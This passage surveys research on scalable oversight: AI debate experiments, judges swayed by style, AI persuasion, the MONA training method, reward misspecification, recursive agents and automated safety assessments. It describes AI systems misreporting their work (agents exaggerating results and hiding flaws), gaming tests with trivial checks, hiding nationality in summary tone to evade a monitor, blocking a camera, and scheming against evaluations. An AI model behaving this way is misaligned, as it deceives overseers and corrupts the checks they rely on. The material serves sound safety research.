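| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but was still significant. The gains in the second and third rows were not significant. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the critic's skill and the judge's habits, or to rule out that more capable models do better for other reasons.

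Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairs where debate helped. In practice, this protocol worked much like the single critic in recursive reward modelling, except that the judge had to look for the decisive point in a longer text.

### Facts that people could not look up

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study with human judges, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar facts. The researchers chose 10 scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, and wrote 10 pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. They recruited people online to say which statement in a pair was true, read a debate about it, and answer again. The two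 debaters had three turns each, of up to 100 words per turn. The debates were not recursive, and people read all six turns before answering again.

Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

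The debate group started about 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The gap between the two groups' final scores is also small enough to be chance. Another 232 people read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Combined with the original 92, their accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This smaller gain is probably a better estimate, and judges were still wrong about two times in five.

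One of the debates shows why the task was hard. The true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater pointed out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. Whether Concorde carried passengers is an ideal leaf, because anyone can quickly look it up. But Carro and colleagues had told participants not to consult outside sources, and the debaters had no genuine quotations to offer. Participants had to decide which debater to believe, so the experiment measured how well they judged arguments, not how well they checked facts.

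The researchers also tested whether people learned something that carried over to related questions. Eighty-nine people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, after the debate about the American ban, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the later figure was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the basic condition. With so few people, the result is also compatible with no benefit.

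Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. The researchers put judges who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. These were the same people as before, so the result is not independent evidence that debate works. Groups that discussed the debate did not become more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

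AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models already answered most questions correctly, so the debate could do little to raise their accuracy and could still mislead them.

Adding judges did not reliably help when they were all copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with beliefs assigned by the researchers, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

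The authors wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. They also acknowledge that the questions are simple in structure and require knowledge rather than the long chains of reasoning that recursive debate was meant to break up.

### Winning by style

An honest debater needs the judge to respond to evidence more than to presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether judges do this, using detective stories whose culprit was known. In each debate, which was also not recursive, two AI debaters accused different suspects, only one of them correctly. Each debater took three turns, describing the case, making an accusation, and replying to the other side. They could interpret the evidence differently but had instructions not to invent any. The 369 participants each read one complete dialogue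 without having seen the story, then named a culprit.

The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They used four techniques: emphasising the first information the judge received, hiding a logical fallacy, adding technical language, and making the argument longer. In an invented example of added technical language, "He had the only key" becomes "He retained exclusive custody of the means of access". The researchers sometimes rewrote the speeches of the guilty suspect's accuser and sometimes those of the innocent suspect's accuser, so they could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

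On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split into about 59% for that side. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longest arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not be due to length alone.

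The average probably overstates how well these techniques would work without selection. Before showing the dialogues to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI models and kept a rewritten version only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. But training an AI system to win debates would select techniques in a similar way, since the system keeps whatever works on its judges.

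People chose correctly 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Part of this difference could come from the stories rather than the speaking order. The real culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the four stories and always spoke second in the other two, which may have been harder.

Only 30% of participants identified the side with the rewritten speeches, and those who did were less likely than the others to choose it (48% against 63%). Among the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Careful people may both look for physical evidence and judge better, so telling everyone to look for it might not help. Still, the difference fits the idea that judges do better with claims they can tie to something concrete. Technical language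 can make it harder to see that 99 equals 9 × 11, but judges can still check by multiplying. It can influence them more on a leaf such as "this bleeding risk is acceptable", which they can't check that way.

Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use these techniques, so they did not test whether training would produce them. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that suggest it might. In the first, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the second, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less exploitation than standard training on AI feedback, so debate may reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

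### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

Human judges will also face debaters more persuasive than any person they have met. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. People's agreement with the assigned position on a British policy question rose 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale after talking to an AI system than after talking to one of these debaters.

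Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

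People were poor at telling their partners' false claims from true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

These were not debates, since nobody contradicted the AI. The questions also concerned policy preferences and had no correct answer, and people had no reason to check anything. The results suggest that judges will not catch false claims by themselves, and that a debate without length limits could present more false claims than a judge can handle. They don't show that a dishonest debater would win, because the opponent would be equally quick and persuasive and could point out a false claim.

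Length limits, such as the 100 words per turn that Carro and colleagues allowed, reduce the number of claims but also restrict the honest side. Checking 37 claims at the pace of the fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's study would take about an hour and a half, whereas the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A recursive debate would leave the judge one claim to check, which would take two or three minutes, provided the opponent had picked a false one.

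## Long-running agents: judging a subgoal before the result is known

A debate can leave the judge with one claim to check, but an AI agent that works alone for hours produces mostly actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to write the report on blood thinners. It chooses search terms, opens papers, copies figures into a table, drops some trials, and then writes four pages. Nearly all of these subtasks are instrumental, and the agent sets most of them itself.

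Whoever trains the agent has to decide how to reward each step. One option is to rate the finished report and use that rating to reward all the steps that led to it, as WebGPT did with its search queries. The agent may then learn steps that raise the rating for reasons nobody understands. For example, it might learn to search only for trials that agree with each other, because reports on them are easier to follow. The other option is to rate each step by whether it looks sensible when the agent takes it. This avoids rewarding tricks that nobody understands, but someone has to predict whether the step will help. Search terms are hard to check because they require this kind of prediction.

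### Approving a step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the second option at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA favours the action with the highest

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer rates each action by how much they expect it to help later. The agent can still follow long plans, but training reinforces only steps whose usefulness the overseer can see.

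MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a score from 0 to 1 for each. The tests are scored only on whether they are correct, not on whether they are thorough. In an invented case, thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, so the totals are 1.5 and 1.9. Ordinary training therefore teaches the agent to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the program's score doesn't influence the choice of tests, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial ones, even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick.

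Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model. After ordinary training, the model wrote correct but overly simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the programs were better, although both versions received the same rewards for each step. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, which may have affected what it learned.

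### A hint in the tone

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh, but warned that she had "very little disposable income" when the researchers changed her nationality to English. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible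 without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

A person who read either summary alone could easily have approved it. The problem was how the model later used the summary, and the researchers could see this only by changing one word and comparing the results. The monitor does not seem to have caused the hiding, because the model still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

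The last experiment used a simple grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could score with both boxes. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, but the MONA agent did not. The approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, so the overseer's foresight was initially perfect. When the researchers added errors to that foresight, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task at all. Even with large errors, they could find a planning distance that let the agent do the task without learning to block the camera.

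### What approval costs

These results make the difficulty of judging means less serious, because an overseer's wrong forecast may only make the agent less effective, though the loss could be large. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been very unlikely to produce it, since no overseer would have approved. Similarly, a doctor might reject a search for a drug's abandoned laboratory name, even though it would have found an important early trial. Because of this loss of effectiveness, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose tricks people could probably still detect and correct.

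Using results to improve the overseer's forecasts can bring the tricks back. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on how that decision turned out. The model again learned to hint at nationality. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders might notice the hint, correctly predict a high score, and bid up the summary without telling the overseer why.

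MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could write a program that lists the expected answers. If a librarian rated searches by how many of ten well-known trials they found, an agent could search for those ten by name. The agent still has a reason to make a bad step look good to the person approving it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This limit is similar to the one on a leaf, except that the overseer has to judge a step's relevance as well as its correctness.

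### A means rewarded for itself

Approval is a reward for a means. An agent that tries to maximize approval might keep searching and never write the report, just as a system rewarded for every valid lemma could keep proving trivial ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can ruin the result.

Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then moves to the instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1 on arrival and again for each further step it stays. It can stay there or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state. Suppose the large reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step.

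| State | True reward | Flawed reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 5 | 97 |
| Terminal | 100 | 100 | 99 |

A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose the designer gives the agent 5 points for each step in the instrumental state, because that state leads to the goal. A full round then earns 105 points, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result. A reward of 1 point would have been enough to cause this.

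The last column gives each state's value, meaning how much more the best policy earns from that state onwards than from the common state. The instrumental state has a high value because the large reward is one step away. Marklund and colleagues define conflation as mixing value into the reward:

flawed reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

With these numbers, a β of 3% is enough to make the agent stay in the instrumental state.

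People can cause this mistake without designing any rewards. Someone comparing two short clips of an agent's behaviour will often prefer the one that leads to a good outcome later, but standard reward learning assumes the preference is only about what happens in the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data from people comparing single steps in this way, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In the table's example, the agent would then get 97 points for each step it stays in the instrumental state.

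Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent's learned reward gave points for being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Resisting the urge for a minute is a useful early exercise, but because a cured patient leaves and the system then gets no more reward, it might repeat that exercise forever.

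Their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. They expect the same problem wherever the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

The values in the table cause no problem for an agent that looks only one step ahead, as under MONA. From the instrumental state, staying leads to a value of 97 and moving on leads to 99, so the agent moves on. This is an inference from the example; neither paper makes the comparison. The margin is only two points, so an overseer who overrated the instrumental state by three would keep this agent there too. Approval of means therefore seems safer when the agent doesn't sum that approval over time, but the overseer still has to recognise when a means has served its purpose.

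### Feedback on two levels

Another approach, called hierarchical reinforcement learning, is to let one part of a system choose the subgoals and other parts carry them out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested this as a possible route to scalable oversight, but warned that the lower agents might not serve the real goals of the agent above them.

*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) derives conditions under which the arrangement succeeds. In its example, an argumentative essay has 10 arguments of 200 words each, and a person can reliably rate at most 200 words at a time. An upper policy chooses the next argument, and lower policies write it. The person rates only the writing, and the sum of these ratings measures the quality of the essay.

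A lower policy might write an elegant paragraph that strays from the argument and gives the next paragraph nothing to build on. Yan and Lipton prevent this with a large bonus for reaching the chosen goal. If each word can earn at most 1 point, the whole essay can earn at most 2,000. The bonus is at least 4,000, so the policy never gains by missing the goal to get better ratings.

They prove that the system's average shortfall from the best such essay shrinks towards zero with practice. With a standard learning algorithm, it roughly halves each time the number of essays quadruples. Shortfalls in the separate arguments add up rather than multiply, so one weak argument lowers the essay's quality only by its own shortfall. This is much milder than when a single wrong subtask spoils the whole answer, but it depends on the essay's quality being the sum of its arguments' quality.

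People often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to give each a score. Yan and Lipton found that when feedback consists of such comparisons, feedback on the small pieces may not be enough, and people may also have to compare the upper policy's choices. This is probably because someone who prefers one paragraph on cost to another has not said whether a paragraph on safety would have been better than both. Comparing the upper policy's choices is harder because the person has to consider how well the lower policies currently write.

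The guarantees also assume that each goal is achievable and that someone has defined a good set of goals. The learned system can only be as good as that set. Yan and Lipton consider this reasonable for essays, since people know how to write an outline. With numerical ratings, nobody has to decide in advance whether an argument is worth making, because the upper policy learns this from later ratings. The method therefore rewards subgoals by their results, and if the ratings have a weakness, the upper policy could learn to choose arguments that exploit it.

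### Criteria fixed before the work

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, have the AI model itself judge the subtasks. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to hand subtasks to copies of itself, which can hand on smaller subtasks in turn. A program can check the final result, but the model invents the subtasks, so they have no answer key. The method scores them as follows:

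1. Before handing over a subtask, the model writes a rubric, a short list of criteria with weights that add up to 1.
2. A copy attempts the subtask, and the rubric stays as it was.
3. The model scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on each criterion and takes the weighted average. An unfinished attempt gets 0.

Suppose the subtask is to find trials for the report on blood thinners. The rubric might weight "every trial reports major bleeding" at 0.6 and "every trial includes patients over 75" at 0.4. If all the trials report bleeding but only half include older patients, an attempt might score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Fixing the criteria first prevents the model from choosing ones that suit the work it has done. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they start for the same reason. But an attempt could still get full marks while missing the most important trial.

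Lyu and colleagues trained the model to write better rubrics by running the same subtask several times from the same starting point. A program or another AI model checked which attempts had succeeded, and training rewarded rubrics that scored the successful attempts above the failed ones.

They also rewarded the model for handing over useful subtasks. If a solved task has 10 leaves and 6 of them came from one subtask, the model gets 0.6 for handing that subtask over. If the whole task fails, the model gets nothing.

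They tested the method on two text games, one about crafting objects from recipes and one about coordinating several agents. The table compares its average success rates, in percent, with those of Recursive Agent Optimization, an earlier method that marks each subtask as pass or fail.

| Training | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for each subtask | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Untrained rubrics | 72.3 | 51.1 |
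| Trained rubrics | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Trained rubrics and credit for handing over | 74.3 | 65.1 |

In the coordination game, writing criteria in advance helped only after the model had learned which criteria correlate with success. A rubric can separate attempts clearly and still rank them in the wrong order. When Lyu and colleagues also rewarded rubrics for spreading the scores widely, success in the crafting game fell to 65.8%.

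Credit for handing over subtasks made no clear difference in the crafting game. In the coordination game, where subtasks depend on each other more, it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.4% to 22.9%, though success on the medium tasks fell from 92.6% to 85.0%. These are averages over only three training runs.

This credit is a rough measure of relevance because it counts all leaves equally, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how much of the activity took place under a subtask, whether or not that activity was needed. If a useless subtask produced six of ten leaves and the other four solved the task, the useless subtask would get a credit of 0.6.

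In the coordination game, the method reduced the number of calls to the AI judge during training from about 148,000 to 36,000. The remaining verdicts keep the rubrics tied to real success, and a program still checks every final result. The method has to restart a subtask from the same point, which is easy in a text game. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model that writes and applies its own rubrics could drift towards scores that no longer track success. They have not tested the method on real work or larger models. A person could read the rubrics before the work begins, which would take much less time than following every step, but the experiments did not include this.

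### Saved states and traced steps

*Explorer-Zero* can trace backward from a result to show which steps fed into it, but it uses a different check during training. The proposer, which invents each task by carrying it out, can declare subtasks along the way, and the system saves the state of the software each time. A second model, the solver, then attempts the task without seeing how the proposer did it. The solver gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds. If it fails, its reward is the fraction of saved states it reached, such as 0.67 for two of three.

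Partial credit matters because a pass-or-fail reward scores all failures the same. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, there is about an 85% chance that 16 attempts will all fail, in which case the model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. The share of attempts that earned nothing ended near 22% with partial credit and 39% without it.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.7% of the tasks. It completed 45.8% when trained without the subtasks, and 62.7% when trained on human-written tasks instead. Training on Explorer-Zero's tasks first and the human-written ones afterwards raised the figure to 69.2%. The gain from subtasks combines two effects, since they changed both the tasks the proposer invented and the rewards the solver received.

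Matching a saved state is an exact check, but the saved state may be the wrong one. In one published example, the proposer built a playlist in a music app and declared the subtask "create a new playlist and add relevant songs" before it had added any songs. The saved state was therefore an empty playlist, and a solver could earn the credit without adding a song. The proposer also declared logging in as a subtask, although it had been instructed not to, and the automatic filter failed to remove it. A person who compared the descriptions with the saved states would notice both mistakes quickly.

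The researchers used the backward trace only to analyse the proposer's finished work, not to reward it. The trace identifies steps that changed the final state and steps that supplied data to them through the program's variables, so it probably misses some useful steps. In the playlist example, the proposer listed the user's favourite songs, and its later commands contained the songs' numbers typed out. If the proposer read the numbers in the printed list and retyped them, rather than passing them through a variable, the trace would not connect the two steps. An agent that reads 50 abstracts before writing a paragraph on blood thinners passes on nearly all its information by reading and writing in this way.

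Neither the saved states nor the trace can show whether the task was worth doing. *Explorer-Zero* notes that its checks measure whether an agent completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate, and recommends human oversight of consequential actions. If an agent's task is to delete a patient's records, every step may contribute to the result and the final state may exactly match the expected one, even if the deletion is unsafe or inappropriate.

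## Safety assessments of AI systems: when the pieces still need judgement

AI companies have to estimate whether a new system is safe before they release it, and AI agents already do part of the research behind such estimates. Bowkis and colleagues define an overall safety assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). In the plan they examine, human researchers and the current agents produce this assessment together. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the next system, which then helps to assess the one after that, so an error in one assessment can damage all the later ones.

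Bowkis and colleagues assume that the current agents are not sabotaging the research. They argue that the assessment could still look convincing and be badly wrong, mainly because people judge two subtasks poorly. One is deciding what an experiment implies about the next system. The other is combining many uncertain results that share assumptions.

### Why nobody can wait for the answer

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a bad drug may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but less informative. A developer who trains an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback, starting with an imaginary portfolio and then using a real one. A mistake costs money, but the developer can learn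 from it. The direct test of a superintelligent system is to deploy it, and if it turns out to be dangerous, people may have no chance to use what they learn.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements, but later work often corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. That delay did little harm, but a company may deploy an AI system before anyone finds an error in the system's safety assessment.

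### Evidence from a deliberately flawed model

Suppose researchers train a model to lie about a hidden goal, making it a "model organism" (a model with a planted flaw). They then build a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity and catches 95 of 100 lies. This result is easy to check because anyone with access to the model can repeat the 100 tests.

The assessment also has to state how far the result applies to the next system. If that system lies, it will have learned to lie in a different way, and the detector may not work on it. Researchers could split this question further and ask, for example, whether two models that learned to lie in different ways have similar internal activity when they lie. They could test that too, but only on models they can safely study, and someone would again have to judge whether the result applies to the next system.

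Bowkis and colleagues point out that amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all assume that a person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subtask. In safety research, experts may still disagree about some subtasks after the task is split. Their condition for decomposition to help is that each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they leave open how often safety research meets it.

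The judgement about relevance is a component subtask, because "this experiment is strong evidence" appears in the assessment. This judgement is much harder to check than the experiment's code, which is only a means to the assessment.

### Ten favourable studies

People can judge every study correctly and still combine the studies badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, but the readers don't know this. Their paper gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how much this could matter.

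Suppose a system is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a study of it comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is not. Each favourable study then triples the odds that the system is safe. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves a 1 in 59,050 chance that the system is unsafe.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that all ten studies would then look favourable whether or not the system is safe. The calculation becomes:

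P(ten favourable, if safe) = 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.414

P(ten favourable, if unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

risk = 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.414) ≈ 19%

This is more than 11,000 times the first estimate. A checker who went through the ten studies one at a time might find nothing wrong, because each is sound if the assumption is true. For the same reason, picking studies at random would not help, although it protects some debates against scattered errors.

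Giving each study less weight doesn't solve the problem either. A reader who distrusts AI-written research might let each favourable study only double the odds that the system is safe, but ten such studies would still bring the estimated risk down to 1 in 1,025.

More studies that rest on the same assumption can even make things worse:

| Studies, all favourable | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
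|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 29% |
| 4 | 1 in 82 | 13% |
| 10 | 1 in 59,050 | 19% |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 32% |

The risk in the last column rises after the fourth study because even a safe system should get an unfavourable result now and then, so a long run of good results suggests that the studies could only have given good results. After ten, the chance that the assumption is false has risen from 10% to 39%. If it is false, the studies provide no evidence about safety and the risk is still 50%. This possibility accounts for almost all of the 19% risk.

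In this example, nine favourable studies and one unfavourable one would be much more reassuring than ten favourable ones, because the unfavourable result would show that the assumption holds. The risk would then be about 1 in 2,800. In real studies, a false assumption would probably bias the results without completely determining them. Researchers could still use the same idea by running their studies on a model they know to be unsafe. If that model also passes, the good results mean little. If it fails, the studies can detect at least one kind of unsafe model, though someone has to judge whether the next system is similar enough to that model.

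The answer also depends heavily on the 10% chance of a false assumption, which none of the ten studies measured. If that chance is 5% instead, the risk is about 12%, and at 20% the risk is about 29%. To bring the risk below 1%, the researchers would have to know that the chance was less than about 1 in 280.

### Finding what the studies share

Some connections between studies are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique to examine a model, but others are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents may share weights and training data, and that human reviewers share biases. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the next system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

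Comparing the studies in pairs may not be enough to show that their errors are independent. Suppose there are three studies and four equally likely outcomes: only the first is wrong, only the second is, only the third is, or all three are. Each study is then wrong half the time. Knowing whether one study is wrong gives no information about any other single study, so each pair looks independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all their errors were independent.

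Safety engineers sometimes map such connections with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to claims and uses arrows to show which claims depend on which. If someone added the shared assumption to the diagram, the calculation would give the 19% directly. But the assumption is hard to think of, and if it is left out, a reviewer has nothing to check, just as with a skipped subtask.

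A company could avoid combining so many results by having an agent choose a few key studies, but it would then have to trust that choice, which is as hard to judge as a choice of search terms. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a small number of new studies that capture what the full collection found. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the original conclusions, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have less to read, but if all the original studies made the same false assumption, new studies that repeated it might still score very well.

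### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the individual studies. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research*, he attributes the success of sciences such as biology and physics to experiments, which repeatedly test ideas against new data, and to formal methods such as mathematics. Much safety research can use experiments in the same way. If researchers report that a training method makes models lie more often, another team can repeat the training and count the lies.

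He expects AI agents that are good at this kind of research to help with the rest, for instance by running many experiments on oversight methods. One such experiment would train a model on physics problems at the first level of difficulty and test it on the second, which people can still check. A good result would be some evidence that the model can also handle the third level, which people cannot check. The test would not work on a scheming model, which could choose to behave well only on problems people can check. Even if the model is not scheming, someone has to judge whether the step from the second level to the third resembles the step from the first to the second.

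Carlsmith has doubts about how far decomposition can go. He thinks that a giant team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the task into many small ones. But he is asking about research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier to evaluate than superhuman research.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that making the case for a system's safety is partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that AI agents can reach the level of top human safety researchers without major conceptual advances, but he has no test for the step of combining the evidence.

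In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is optimistic partly because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of safety research. One measure is the performance gap recovered, which applies when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of a set of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the model gets 81% after training on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. AI agents can try to raise this number without a person having to judge every idea. But researchers need the correct answers to calculate it, so they can't measure it directly on questions whose answers nobody can check.

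Automated audits provide another measure. One AI model puts the system in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and a second model scores the system's response. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably during 2025. Those models are no longer current, and Bodkin and colleagues mention more recent high-profile incidents at AI companies involving models that were not yet public.

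Leike wants to build a model that is as good at safety research as people are, and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. He expects them to be able to follow the model's work because it is in their own field. His team's research on scalable oversight focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025, but he admits that the team made little progress on them and doesn't really know why.

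If agents turn out to be poor at choosing research ideas, Leike suggests letting them try many, filtering the results, and replicating the most interesting ones many times. Replication protects well against chance results, but much less against a faulty assumption that every replication relies on, as with the extra studies in the table.

### Judgement in routine work

One commenter on *Alignment is not solved* objects that Leike's remedies work only if people can tell where a model is using judgement. A model that writes a large program also decides how to organise the code, what to plot, and which patterns are interesting enough to report. The commenter argues that the model uses judgement throughout the work, and that it is impractical for people to double-check all of it.

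Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in red teaming, where agents try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The agents decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model does. The report might contain a single precise figure, such as three failures in 1,000 tests, that depends on dozens of these decisions.

Leike replied that most such decisions arguably don't matter much. He also expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice shared errors and correct them by changing their instructions to the models.

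He is probably right about most decisions, but it can be hard to tell in advance which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`. If the model being tested can see the name, it may realise that this is a test and behave better than usual, which would make the results worthless. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

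### Work that looks better than it is

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes how AI agents behaved on large tasks that a program could not easily check. The agents, mostly Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often skipped the harder parts, exaggerated what they had done and played down problems.

In one project, AI agents wrote questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the result of an intermediate step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of them, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately named the flaw. The right question can therefore make checking much easier, but the person has to think to ask it.

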